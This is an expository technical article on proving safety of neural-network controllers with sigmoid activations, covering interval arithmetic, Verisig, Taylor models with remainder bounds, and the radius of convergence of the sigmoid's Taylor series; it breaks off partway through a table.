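# Verifying sigmoid neural networks with Taylor series and worst-case error bounds

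## Proving safety for networks with sigmoid activations

A neural network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result, its pre-activation, through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. A classic activation is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Another is tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, the same curve rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Researchers have trained small networks with such activations to steer model cars and quadrotors, where a single bad command can cause a crash. Formal verification aims for a mathematical proof that covers every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

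One way to prove safety is to replace each sigmoid with a short polynomial and an interval that provably contains the resulting error. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, developed this method for networks that control physical systems. It grew out of their earlier method, which was exact in theory but ran slowly.

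### The verification question

In the simpler version of the problem, which concerns only the network, the verifier must show that every input in a given set leads to an output that meets a given condition. The harder version concerns the closed loop, meaning the network together with the physical system it steers, called the plant. Every T seconds, the network reads the plant's sensors and issues a command that stays fixed until the next reading. The verifier must show that, from every state in a given initial set, the plant's state x(t) stays safe at all later times t. Checking the network's outputs alone is not enough, because a steering command that is harmless at one speed may be dangerous at another.

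Both versions depend on the reachable set, which is all the outputs or states that the system can produce from the given starting points. Verifiers can rarely compute this set exactly, so they compute an over-approximation, which contains the whole reachable set and usually more.

Interval arithmetic is the most basic way to get a bound. It replaces each number with an interval and each operation with a rule for intervals. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. An increasing function, such as σ, maps an interval to the interval between its values at the two endpoints.

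An example from Ivanov and colleagues shows the arithmetic at work on one neuron. A plant has two state variables, x₁ in [0, 0.1] and x₂ in [−0.1, 0.5], and its sensor reading is

y = 2x₁² + 3x₂² − 0.4x₁x₂ + x₁, give or take 0.01.

The four terms lie in [0, 0.02], [0, 0.75], [−0.02, 0.004] and [0, 0.1]. Adding them and the error of ±0.01 gives a range of [−0.03, 0.884] for y. The neuron computes σ(0.2y + 0.1), so its pre-activation lies in [0.094, 0.2768] and its output in roughly [0.5234, 0.5688].

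These bounds are correct but loose, because interval arithmetic does not account for the same x₂ appearing in both the second and third terms. The third term reaches −0.02 only when x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.5, where the second term is 0.75, not 0. The reading actually stays within [−0.01, 0.86], and the neuron's output never exceeds 0.5676.

Now suppose that safety requires an output below 0.57. The computed upper bound is 0.5688, so the verifier returns "proved". If the limit is 0.568 instead, the bound exceeds it and the verifier returns "unknown", even though the property is true. The over-approximation is larger than the true set, and this excess is called conservatism. Conservatism prevents the verifier from proving some true properties, but it does not affect soundness. A verifier is sound if every property it declares proved is true of the model it analysed. After an "unknown", the property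 may hold, or the set may contain a real violation.

### Why ReLU networks have an exact encoding

Early verification tools dealt almost entirely with another activation, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Its graph consists of two straight pieces, and a solver can represent it without any error. Suppose a pre-activation z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Introduce a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and require of the neuron's output a that

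a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·d, a ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

These inequalities force a = z when d = 1 and a = 0 when d = 0. Encoding every neuron this way turns the network into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a set of linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. If the safety condition is also linear, a solver can search for an input that violates it, and the network is safe if none exists. The problem is NP-complete, so the search can take very long, but it always ends because there are finitely many cases.

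A finite number of straight pieces cannot reproduce a sigmoid exactly. A solver can instead bound the curve above and below with piecewise-linear functions, which Ivanov and colleagues implemented as an alternative to their own method. But the program then describes an over-approximation of the network, so the encoding loses the exactness that made it attractive. The plant causes a second difficulty, which also affects ReLU controllers. Its equations of motion often contain cosines, tangents or products of variables, and a linear program cannot express those either.

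### Whether an exact algorithm could exist

A problem is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance of it correctly in finitely many steps. Alfred Tarski gave such an algorithm for statements about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison, and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". This language can't express sigmoid networks because σ contains an exponential.

For a network with one hidden layer, a change of variables can remove the exponential. Take a single neuron h = σ(y/2 + b) with y in [α, β], and write s = e^(−y/2). Then

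h·(1 + s·e^(−b)) = 1,

which is a polynomial equation in h and s as long as e^(−b) is a rational number. The new variable s runs from e^(−β/2) to e^(−α/2), so those two numbers should be rational as well. The general proof does the same for all neurons at once. It divides the inputs by d₀, the product of the denominators of the first-layer weights, so that every weight becomes an integer and every exponential a product of whole powers of the new variables. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is decidable for one hidden layer if the inputs range over intervals [αⱼ, βⱼ], the weights are rational, the output condition belongs to Tarski's language, and the numbers e^(bᵢ), e^(αⱼ/d₀) and e^(βⱼ/d₀) are all rational.

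A trained network will hardly ever satisfy that last condition, because a computer stores every bias as a rational number, and e raised to a nonzero rational power is always irrational. The 2020 article also requires all parameters to be rational, which, read literally, would allow only hidden-layer biases of zero. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) gives an earlier version of the theorem that requires only the first-layer weights to be rational, which makes better sense. The suggested remedies are to alter the network's parameters by an arbitrarily small amount or to widen the input intervals slightly. Either change is harmless in practice, though the theorem then applies to a slightly different problem from the original.

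The substitution fails for networks with a second hidden layer. That layer exponentiates h, which already depends on s, and the same substitution cannot turn both exponentials into polynomials. The safety claim is then a statement in Tarski's language extended with the exponential function. Whether that language is decidable is known as Tarski's exponential function problem, which has been open since the 1950s. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that it is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds, and Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, reached the same conditional result by a new method.

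Schanuel's conjecture concerns complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that no combination of them with rational coefficients, not all zero, equals zero. As stated in *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026), it says that the field generated by z₁, …, zₙ and e^(z₁), …, e^(zₙ) has transcendence degree at least n. This means that at least n of these 2n numbers satisfy no nonzero polynomial equation with rational coefficients among themselves. The conjecture is useful for algorithms that must decide whether two exponential expressions are equal. A computer can show that they differ by calculating enough digits, but no number of digits shows that they are equal. If the conjecture is true, equality can arise only in limited ways, so a systematic search for the reason must end. *Algorithmic Applications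 of Schanuel's Conjecture*, by Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues, surveys a family of algorithms that depend on the conjecture in this way, for termination or for correctness. A proof does not seem near, as *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026) describes the conjecture as widely open for the complex exponential.

A cleverer argument about networks apparently cannot avoid the logic problem. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proved that verifying networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and one logarithmic activation is decidable if and only if Tarski's enlarged language is. An exact verifier that always terminated on this class of networks would therefore settle Tarski's question.

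The Verisig paper points out that the network verification problem becomes decidable if every constraint may be off by some fixed rational δ. Isac and colleagues cite earlier work showing that computing a network's range to within a tolerance ε on the output is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU. These results are a decent reason to pursue enclosures with a controlled error rather than exact answers.

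No algorithm can decide in general whether a closed loop that runs forever with a ReLU controller will reach a bad state. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann) proves this using a controller with three inputs and three outputs and a plant that only copies the controller's command into the next state. This loop can simulate a two-counter machine, a simple computer for which no algorithm can decide whether a given program halts. Much of the practical work on closed loops checks a finite number of control steps.

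### Verisig: the sigmoid as a differential equation

When Ivanov and his co-authors began work on Verisig, mature tools already existed for computing the reachable sets of hybrid systems. A hybrid system has a finite number of modes, each with its own differential equations, and it can reset its variables when it jumps from one mode to another. A car with a gearbox is one example. Verisig rewrites the network as a hybrid system so that an existing tool can analyse it together with the plant it controls.

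The rewriting uses the fact that the sigmoid's derivative is a simple function of the sigmoid: σ′ = σ(1 − σ). Introduce an artificial time t and define g(t, x) = σ(tx). By the chain rule,

dg/dt = x·g·(1 − g), with g(0, x) = 1/2 and g(1, x) = σ(x).

A tool that can solve differential equations can therefore evaluate a neuron without a built-in sigmoid function. It starts at g(0) = 1/2 and integrates the equation to t = 1, where the value of g is the neuron's output. For the largest pre-activation in the example above, x = 0.2768, g starts at 0.5 with slope 0.2768 × 0.25 = 0.0692 and reaches about 0.5688. If x ranges over an interval, the reachable set of g at t = 1 is the range of the neuron's output.

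Each layer becomes one mode, in which all its neurons evolve in parallel. Each neuron needs two variables: the value g, which changes over time, and the pre-activation x, which stays constant. At t = 1 the system jumps, computing the next layer's pre-activations from the weights and biases and resetting every g to 1/2 and the artificial clock to zero. A network with L layers of N neurons becomes a hybrid system with L + 1 modes and 2N variables, plus the clock and the output. The plant's clock does not advance during this process.

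This translation is exact. The set of outputs that the network can produce equals the reachable set of the hybrid system's output variable in the last mode. Over-approximation is introduced only when a tool computes that set. The authors used Flow*, a program that encloses the solutions of nonlinear differential equations.

Ivanov and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning problem in which an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain the momentum to climb another. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output. They wanted to prove that the car reaches its goal with a score of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. Because the controller behaves very differently at the two ends of this range, they split it into 13 pieces and analysed each separately. The proof succeeded for 12 pieces and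 failed for [−0.6, −0.59]. When they simulated the car from −0.6, it scored 88, so the failed proof reflected a real fault in the controller, not just a conservative analysis.

### From integration to a polynomial

Verisig requires a lot of computation because it integrates every neuron. Flow* advances from t = 0 to t = 1 in short steps. At each step, it constructs a polynomial approximation to the solution for all the variables of the layer together and proves a bound on its error. On Mountain Car, with three layers of activations, 100 control steps require 300 such integrations for each piece of the starting range. Almost all of this work goes into values of g between t = 0 and t = 1, although only the value at t = 1 is needed and there is a formula for it.

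The 2020 article drops the artificial time. Flow* already stores the sets it computes as Taylor models, each made up of a polynomial and a remainder interval that together enclose a function over a stated domain. All the sigmoid's derivatives are available in advance, so Ivanov and colleagues could write down its Taylor model directly. The verifier first uses interval arithmetic to find an interval containing the pre-activation. It then expands σ in a Taylor series around the interval's midpoint, cuts the series off at a chosen order (the highest power kept), and bounds the error from the omitted terms with Taylor's theorem.

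For the neuron in the example, the pre-activation z lies in an interval with midpoint 0.1854 and half-width w = 0.0914. At order 2 the replacement is

σ(z) = 0.54622 + 0.24786·(z − 0.1854) − 0.01146·(z − 0.1854)² + e,

where the error e is smaller than 0.00002 everywhere on the interval. Evaluating the neuron now means substituting the Taylor model of z into this formula, which takes additions and multiplications of polynomials and no differential equation. The network still takes its place in the same hybrid system as the plant, but its layers have become plain jumps with no motion in between. On the four systems that the authors tested, the change made verification about ten times faster with no loss of precision. It also gave them a direct handle on the error, because both quantities that determine its bound, the order of the polynomial and the interval on which it has to hold, are in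 plain view.

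## Bounding the error of a truncated Taylor series

A Taylor polynomial matches a function's value and first few derivatives at one point. How far the function can stray from it elsewhere depends on the next derivative, and Taylor's theorem with the Lagrange remainder makes this precise. Let f have k + 1 derivatives on an interval with midpoint c and half-width w, which is half the interval's length. Then for every x in the interval

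f(x) = f(c) + f′(c)·(x − c) + … + f⁽ᵏ⁾(c)/k! · (x − c)ᵏ + Rₖ(x),

Rₖ(x) = f⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾(ξ)/(k + 1)! · (x − c)ᵏ⁺¹,

where ξ is some point between c and x. The theorem gives no way to find ξ, which changes with x. A verifier gets round this by bounding the derivative over the whole interval. If f⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ stays between q and Q there, then Rₖ(x) lies between q·(x − c)ᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1)! and Q·(x − c)ᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1)!, in one order or the other.

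The method of Ivanov and colleagues uses this bound on the remainder for each neuron. The verifier computes the Taylor polynomial around the midpoint of the pre-activation's interval, then finds q and Q for the next derivative. It returns the polynomial and an interval that contains every possible value of Rₖ.

The remainder interval must account for the sign of the error. If the (k + 1)th derivative has the same sign on both sides of the midpoint c, the error does too when k + 1 is even, because (x − c)ᵏ⁺¹ is never negative, but it changes sign at c when k + 1 is odd, because the power does. The error is always zero at x = c, so a valid remainder interval must contain zero.

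Loose interval arithmetic affects only the size of the remainder, because the verifier substitutes the pre-activation's Taylor model, not its interval, into the polynomial. In the single-neuron example, interval arithmetic gave a half-width of 0.0914 instead of the exact 0.087. At order 2 the remainder grows with the cube of the half-width, so the looser interval makes an already very small remainder about 16 percent larger.

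The same method works for functions of several variables. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, use it for the known part of a plant's equations. They expand around the midpoint of a box, keep the linear terms, and bound the remainder by ½·ρᵀHρ, where ρ lists the half-widths of the box and the matrix H, found by interval arithmetic, bounds the absolute values of all second derivatives over the box. The sigmoid's derivatives have a simple form, so there is a better way to bound them.

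### The derivatives of the sigmoid

Write s = σ(x). Since σ′ = s(1 − s), the chain rule turns any polynomial in s into another polynomial in s: if σ⁽ⁿ⁾ = P(s), then σ⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = P′(s)·s(1 − s). Starting from the first derivative, this gives

σ′ = s − s²

σ″ = s − 3s² + 2s³

σ‴ = s − 7s² + 12s³ − 6s⁴

σ⁗ = s − 15s² + 50s³ − 60s⁴ + 24s⁵.

A program therefore needs one exponential to get s, and every derivative then follows by multiplication and addition.

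The coefficients follow a pattern that Ali Minai and Ronald Williams studied in *On the Derivatives of the Sigmoid* (1993). It is clearest when each derivative is a sum of products of s and 1 − s. Rządkowski, Głażewska and Sawińska (2014), in *A new approach to the logistic function with some applications*, give a formula equivalent to

σ⁽ⁿ⁾ = Σ (−1)ʲ · A(n, j) · sʲ⁺¹ · (1 − s)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to n − 1.

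The A(n, j) are the Eulerian numbers. A(n, j) counts the orderings of 1, …, n in which exactly j entries stand directly before a larger one. Of the six orderings of 1, 2, 3, the descending one has no such entry, the ascending one has two, and the other four have one each. The third derivative accordingly has the coefficients 1, 4 and 1:

σ‴ = s(1 − s)³ − 4s²(1 − s)² + s³(1 − s).

It may seem odd that a count of orderings turns up here, but differentiation and counting obey the same rule. Differentiating sᵃ(1 − s)ᵇ with respect to x gives a·sᵃ(1 − s)ᵇ⁺¹ − b·sᵃ⁺¹(1 − s)ᵇ. Each coefficient of the next derivative is therefore a weighted sum of two neighbouring coefficients of the current one:

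A(n + 1, j) = (j + 1)·A(n, j) + (n − j + 1)·A(n, j − 1).

Inserting n + 1 into an ordering of 1, …, n gives this same recurrence. Ivanov and colleagues use the connection to precompute the numbers, so their verifier can look up high-order derivatives in a table.

Multiplying out the brackets gives plain powers of s again, with coefficients built from Stirling numbers of the second kind, which count the ways to divide a set into a given number of nonempty groups. The 7 in the third derivative, for instance, is the number of ways to divide four objects into two groups. In *The Sigmoid Function and the Universal Approximation Theorem*, Bryant, Woodcock and Foster (2026) proved this version for every n in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, following Minai and Williams. They also proved that σ′ never exceeds 1/4. A verifier's soundness depends on formulas like these, so it is good to have them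 machine-checked.

### Exact bounds from critical points

Interval arithmetic could bound these polynomials directly, but the bounds would be loose. In the single-neuron example, s lies between 0.5235 and 0.5688. Evaluating the third derivative, s − 7s² + 12s³ − 6s⁴, term by term over that range gives [−0.647, 0.408], but its true values lie between −0.1239 and −0.1157. The repeated variable again causes the overestimate, and a remainder based on the loose range would be about five times too large.

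Checking critical points avoids this. On a closed interval, a smooth function takes its largest and smallest values either at the endpoints or where its derivative is zero. The critical points of σ⁽ⁿ⁾ are the zeros of σ⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, which are the roots of a fixed polynomial in s, so a program can compute them once and store them. Because σ is increasing, the pre-activation interval [l, u] corresponds to the interval [σ(l), σ(u)] for s. The verifier evaluates σ⁽ⁿ⁾ at both ends of this interval and at any stored root in between, and the smallest and largest results are the exact q and Q.

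Setting p = s(1 − s) makes the roots easier to find. The value of p ranges from 0 to its maximum of 1/4 at s = 1/2. Every odd derivative is a polynomial in p alone, and every even derivative is 1 − 2s times such a polynomial. The same roots give the largest absolute value of each derivative over the whole real line.

- The first derivative is p itself, so its maximum is 1/4.
- The second derivative is p(1 − 2s). Its critical points satisfy 1 − 6p = 0, so p = 1/6 and s = 1/2 ± √3/6, or about 0.211 and 0.789. There |1 − 2s| = √3/3, and the largest absolute value is √3/18 ≈ 0.0962.
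- The third derivative is p(1 − 6p). Its critical points are s = 1/2, where it equals −1/8, and s = 1/2 ± √6/6, where p = 1/12 and it equals 1/24. The largest absolute value is 0.125.
- The fourth derivative is p(1 − 2s)(1 − 12p), with critical points where 1 − 30p + 120p² = 0. The roots are p ≈ 0.2104 and p ≈ 0.0396, and the absolute values there are about 0.1277 and 0.0191.
- The fifth derivative is p(1 − 30p + 120p²). It equals 1/4 at s = 1/2. At its other critical points, where 1 − 60p + 360p² = 0, its absolute value is at most about 0.1201.

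Ivanov and colleagues find the local optima of the sigmoid's derivatives analytically up to the fourth derivative and suggest conservative numerical bounds for higher ones. With the substitution p, finding the local optima of the fifth derivative still only requires solving a quadratic equation.

Because tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, each differentiation multiplies by another 2, so the nth derivative of tanh at x is 2ⁿ⁺¹ times the nth derivative of σ at 2x.

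| Derivative | Where σ's is largest in absolute value | Maximum for σ | Maximum for tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s = 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | s ≈ 0.211 and 0.789 | 0.0962 | 0.770 |
| 3 | s = 0.5 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 4 | s ≈ 0.301 and 0.699 | 0.1277 | 4.086 |
| 5 | s = 0.5 | 0.25 | 16 |

The errors in the tanh column are larger only because of the change of scale. Bounding tanh on an interval of half-width w is the same as bounding σ on an interval of half-width 2w and doubling the error.

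With these maxima, a verifier could skip the critical points. At order 2, for example, the error of a sigmoid is at most 0.125·w³/6, or about 0.0208·w³, on any interval. The local bounds are tighter for nearly saturated neurons, whose output is close to 0 or 1. At x = 4, the third derivative is only about 0.0158, an eighth of its maximum.

### The single-neuron example

The pre-activation of Ivanov and colleagues' neuron lies in [0.094, 0.2768], so c = 0.1854 and w = 0.0914. The remainder of the second-order Taylor polynomial depends on σ‴. With s = σ(x), the critical points of σ‴ are at s = 0.5 and s ≈ 0.092 and 0.908, all outside the neuron's range of 0.5235 to 0.5688. σ‴ is therefore monotonic on the interval, rising from −0.1239 at the left end to −0.1208 at the centre and −0.1157 at the right end.

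The 2020 article gives q = −0.1208 and Q = −0.1157 and concludes that the remainder lies between q·0.0914³/6 and Q·0.0914³/6, which is the interval from −1.54 × 10⁻⁵ to −1.47 × 10⁻⁵. This interval is wrong because it excludes zero, and the error at the centre c is exactly zero. One mistake is that the printed q and Q are the values at the centre and at the right end, so they cover only points to the right of c. The other is that the example replaces the distance z − c with its largest value, 0.0914, in both bounds. This is harmless for the lower bound but makes the upper one invalid, because the error approaches zero as z approaches c.

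The correct calculation treats the halves separately, using w³/6 = 1.2726 × 10⁻⁴:

- To the right of c, (z − c)³ is positive and σ‴ is negative, so the error is between −0.1208·w³/6 ≈ −1.54 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.
- To the left of c, both factors are negative, so the error is between 0 and 0.1239·w³/6 ≈ 1.58 × 10⁻⁵.

The remainder interval is therefore [−1.54 × 10⁻⁵, 1.58 × 10⁻⁵]. The article states the general theorem correctly and mentions that points left of the centre need similar bounds, so only the example is wrong. A verifier that used the printed interval as its remainder would be unsound, because at the left end of the range the true output lies about 3 × 10⁻⁵ above the highest value that the enclosure allows. Even a violation this small invalidates a proof. Sampling a few points, including the centre, would expose this kind of mistake.

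Direct evaluation of the error shows how tight the corrected interval is. Here σ‴ is negative throughout, so the error decreases with z and its extreme values, −1.522 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.549 × 10⁻⁵, occur at the two ends of the interval. The Lagrange bound exceeds the true error by less than 2 percent. Rounding can have a larger effect than this gap. Writing σ(c) as 0.54622 instead of 0.5462177 shifts the polynomial by about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and a sound tool has to add such amounts to the remainder.

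The first-order remainder uses σ″, which ranges from −0.0337 to −0.0117 over the input interval. Since (z − c)² is never negative, the error lies in [−1.41 × 10⁻⁴, 0]. This bound is about nine times the second-order bound in absolute value, but the error interval is only four and a half times as wide because it lies entirely on one side of zero. The first-order bound is also looser, at 27 percent above the largest true error of 1.11 × 10⁻⁴, because the Lagrange form applies the derivative's worst value across the whole input interval. Over that interval, σ″ changes by a factor of nearly three, while σ‴ hardly changes.

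### Bounds from the complex plane

Critical points become a nuisance at high orders, where the polynomials have many roots. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, derive several other bounds by treating the sigmoid as a function of a complex number z. The denominator 1 + e^(−z) is zero when z = ±iπ, ±3iπ, ±5iπ and so on. At these points, called poles, the sigmoid becomes infinite. It equals a sum with one term for each pair of poles:

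σ(x) = 1/2 + Σ 2x / (x² + π²(2n + 1)²), summed over n = 0, 1, 2, ….

Each term splits into two fractions of the form 1/(x − pole), which are easy to differentiate any number of times. A real number x is at least π(2n + 1) away from the nth pair of poles, so replacing every distance by this minimum gives a bound valid for all real x:

|σ⁽ʲ⁾(x)| ≤ (2·j!/πʲ⁺¹) · (1 + 1/3ʲ⁺¹ + 1/5ʲ⁺¹ + …).

For j = 1 the sum in brackets is π²/8, and the bound is exactly 1/4. For j = 3 and j = 5 the bound is exactly 1/8 and 1/4, respectively. These values match the critical-point calculation because, for odd j, all the terms have the same sign at x = 0, so nothing cancels and the bound is attained. For even j the terms partly cancel at every x, so the bound is too high. It is 0.136 instead of 0.0962 for the second derivative, and 0.158 instead of 0.1277 for the fourth.

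Substituting the formula into the Lagrange remainder bounds the error at order k by roughly (2/π)·(w/π)ᵏ⁺¹. The factorials cancel, leaving a power of w/π, so the bound grows with k on wide intervals, where w exceeds π.

Evaluating the differentiated series on the interval itself gives a sharper bound. Xie and Alanwar do this for the function 1/(1 + x²), which has a similar formula. They compute the derivative on a grid of points with spacing δ, take the largest absolute value, and add δ/2 times a uniform bound on the next derivative. Between grid points, the derivative's absolute value cannot exceed the largest grid value by more than this added term, so the result is sound. The same method works for the sigmoid if the verifier also bounds the infinitely many terms it leaves out of the series.

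Cauchy's estimate bounds a function's derivatives without needing a formula for them. If a function has no poles in a disc of radius r around a point, and its absolute value there is at most M, then its nth derivative at that point is at most n!·M/rⁿ in absolute value. Xie and Alanwar apply this estimate around every point of the interval, with discs of radius r, to bound the Lagrange remainder by M·(w/r)ᵏ⁺¹. They also apply it at the midpoint alone, with a larger disc of radius R > w, to bound each coefficient of the Taylor series separately. The bounds on the omitted terms then form a geometric series with the sum M·(w/R)ᵏ⁺¹/(1 − w/R).

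A larger disc makes the power smaller, but M grows without limit as the disc approaches a pole. For the single neuron at order 2, the best radius is about 2.5, and the two versions give 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.02 × 10⁻⁴. Both are more than six times the 1.58 × 10⁻⁵ obtained from the critical points, because they use only the size of the function.

Trivially, the error is also at most the largest absolute value of the function plus the largest absolute value of the polynomial. For the single neuron, this bound is about 1.14, which is useless for a quantity that lies between 0 and 1.

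A verifier can compute several of these bounds for the same polynomial and use the smallest, since each is at least as large as the polynomial's worst error. Xie and Alanwar compute the whole family of bounds for every call, trying a range of radii, and keep the minimum. The idea is old in interval analysis, but they found no earlier reachability tool that builds its remainders this way.

How much taking the minimum helps depends on the function and the interval. Xie and Alanwar tested it on second-order polynomials for 1/(1 + x²) around zero, comparing it with the common method of bounding the third derivative by interval arithmetic. At half-width 0.1, the minimum was 6 percent tighter. At half-width 4, it was 967 times tighter and within a factor of 1.2 of the true error, because the minimum was then the trivial bound. This improvement matters less than its size suggests, since the polynomial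 is a poor approximation on such a wide interval. For a sigmoid on a narrow interval, the critical-point bound is already so close to the true error that taking the minimum helps little.

### Sharp enclosures

The Lagrange bound has a built-in inefficiency, because it allows ξ to be anywhere in the interval for every x. Streeter and Dillon (2023), in *Sharp Taylor Polynomial Enclosures in One Dimension*, remove it for a large class of functions. Their enclosures differ slightly in form from Taylor models. A Taylor model adds a fixed error interval to the polynomial, whereas theirs puts the uncertainty into the last coefficient:

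f(x) ∈ Tₖ₋₁(x) + I·(x − c)ᵏ,

where Tₖ₋₁ is the Taylor polynomial of order k − 1 and I is an interval. The enclosure has zero width at x = c and widens away from it. The narrowest possible I runs from the smallest to the largest value of the ratio

r(x) = (f(x) − Tₖ₋₁(x)) / (x − c)ᵏ

over the interval. Finding those two values would normally require a search. Streeter and Dillon proved that if the kth derivative of f only increases or only decreases on the interval, then so does r. The sharp interval therefore runs between the values of r at the two endpoints, and computing it takes two evaluations of f. For k = 1 this is easy to picture: r(x) is the slope of the straight line from the point at c to the point at x, and if the slope of the curve keeps increasing, so does the slope of that line. For larger k, the proof writes the derivative of r as a weighted integral of f⁽ᵏ⁾ and works out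 its sign.

For the exponential function around 1/2 on the interval [0, 2], with k = 2, the Lagrange method puts the last coefficient in [0.5, 3.6945], while the sharp interval is [0.70255, 1.4522]. As the interval around c shrinks, the Lagrange interval becomes at least k + 1 times as wide as the sharp one. This factor comes from the next term of the Taylor series. Over a short distance ε from c, the Lagrange interval for the coefficient is about |f⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾(c)|·ε/k! wide, while r changes by only about |f⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾(c)|·ε/(k + 1)!.

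The theorem applies to the sigmoid on any interval that contains no critical point of the relevant derivative. If the interval does contain one, Streeter and Dillon use the Lagrange bound with the exact range of the derivative, which they compute from the stored roots. For the single neuron with k = 3, the Lagrange method gives [−0.02065, −0.01928] for the cubic coefficient and the sharp method gives [−0.02028, −0.01994]. The second interval is four times narrower, as the theory predicts.

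The benefit to a verifier is much smaller than this suggests. A second-order Taylor model must put the whole cubic term into its remainder, not only the uncertainty about its coefficient, so the sharp bound shrinks the remainder by less than 2 percent here. The verifier could instead move the midpoint of the coefficient interval into the polynomial, making it third-order. This leaves a remainder of ±1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the sharp interval and ±5.2 × 10⁻⁷ with the Lagrange one. But the ordinary third-order Taylor polynomial with its own Lagrange remainder does about as well as the sharp interval, with an error in [0, 1.9 × 10⁻⁷]. Streeter and Dillon suggest that their enclosures could tighten Taylor models and leave the question to future work. For a single sigmoid on a narrow interval, raising the order by one achieves most of the same effect.

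### Automatic bounds for composite functions

Each sharp enclosure covers a single elementary function. The AutoBound algorithm from *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series* (Streeter and Dillon, 2022) combines these into enclosures for larger formulas. It splits a formula into elementary steps, much as automatic differentiation does. For each intermediate result, it keeps an interval of possible values and a polynomial whose coefficients may be intervals.

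Take exp(x²) around 0.2, for x in [−0.5, 0.5], with a quadratic enclosure as the goal. The inner step v = x² has the exact expansion

v = 0.04 + 0.4·(x − 0.2) + (x − 0.2)²,

and its values lie in [0, 0.25]. On that range the sharp enclosure of the exponential around 0.04 is

exp(v) ∈ 1.0408 + 1.0408·(v − 0.04) + [0.51353, 0.55883]·(v − 0.04)².

Substituting the first formula into the second gives a polynomial of degree 4 in x − 0.2. Since x − 0.2 lies in [−0.7, 0.3], AutoBound reduces the degree to 2 by replacing (x − 0.2)³ with [−0.7, 0.3]·(x − 0.2)² and (x − 0.2)⁴ with [0, 0.49]·(x − 0.2)². The resulting quadratic coefficient is [0.81728, 1.5382].

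The alternative is to write out the second derivative of the whole formula and evaluate it with interval arithmetic, where repeated variables again loosen the result. For exp(x)/(2 + x) around 0 on [−1, 1], this puts the quadratic coefficient in [−2.64, 4.04]. AutoBound's interval, [−0.14076, 0.69674], is one eighth as wide. Streeter and Dillon proved an improvement by a factor of at least k + 1 on small intervals when the input function is a polynomial. They have no general theorem about tightness, and AutoBound's bounds for a composite function are usually not sharp.

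Bounding the sigmoid as a single function makes use of its exact derivatives. Building it from an exponential, a sum and a reciprocal would lose this advantage. Xie and Alanwar had a worse problem with softmax, which generalises the sigmoid to several competing inputs. When they built it from exponentials and a reciprocal, the computed range of the denominator included zero on wide input sets, although the true denominator is always positive, so the bound was useless. They then rewrote softmax in terms of the sigmoid and softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), and bounded each of these as a single function.

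## Why a higher order helps on narrow ranges and fails on wide ones

The uniform error bound for a sigmoid is roughly (2/π)·(w/π)ᵏ⁺¹, where k is the order and w is the half-width of the interval. As k rises, the bound shrinks if w is below π and grows if w is above π. On a wide interval around zero, the actual error grows too, because the Taylor polynomial itself moves away from the sigmoid.

### Poles and the radius of convergence

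A Taylor series can diverge at a point where the function itself is well behaved. *Ghosts of Softmax* (Sao, 2026), a study of safe step sizes in neural network training, gives the example of 1/(x + a) with a > 0, expanded around zero. At x = 2a the function equals 1/(3a), but the partial sums of the series are 1/a, −1/a, 3/a, −5/a, 11/a and so on, moving further from the true value with each term. The series diverges there because the function becomes infinite at x = −a, a singularity on the other side of zero. A Taylor series converges at points closer to its center than the nearest singularity and diverges at points farther away, in every direction.

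The sigmoid has no singularity on the real line, and its nearest poles in the complex plane are z = ±iπ. From a real midpoint m, each is a distance |m| away horizontally and π vertically, so the radius of convergence is

d = √(m² + π²).

The Taylor series around m converges when |x − m| < d and diverges when |x − m| > d. For tanh, the nearest poles are ±iπ/2, so the formula for d uses π/2 ≈ 1.57 instead of π.

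The condition becomes simpler in terms of the endpoints. An interval [l, u] has midpoint (l + u)/2 and half-width (u − l)/2, and squaring both sides of w < d gives

−l·u < π² ≈ 9.87.

The series therefore converges on all of [−3, 3] but not on all of [−4, 4]. It also converges on every interval that lies entirely on one side of zero, however wide. But convergence can be too slow to be useful. On [−1, 9], for example, the ratio w/d is 0.98, and reducing the error to one millionth requires an order of several hundred.

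### Order against half-width

The table gives the bound sup|σ⁽ⁿ⁾|·wⁿ/n! on the remainder at order n − 1 for intervals centred at zero, where "sup" is the largest value over the real line. sup|σ⁽ⁿ⁾| is 1/4 for the fifth derivative, 17/16 for the seventh and 31/4 for the ninth.

| Half-width w | n = 5 (order 4) | n = 7 (order 6) | n = 9 (order 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0021 | 0.00021 | 0.000021 |
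| 2 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.011 |
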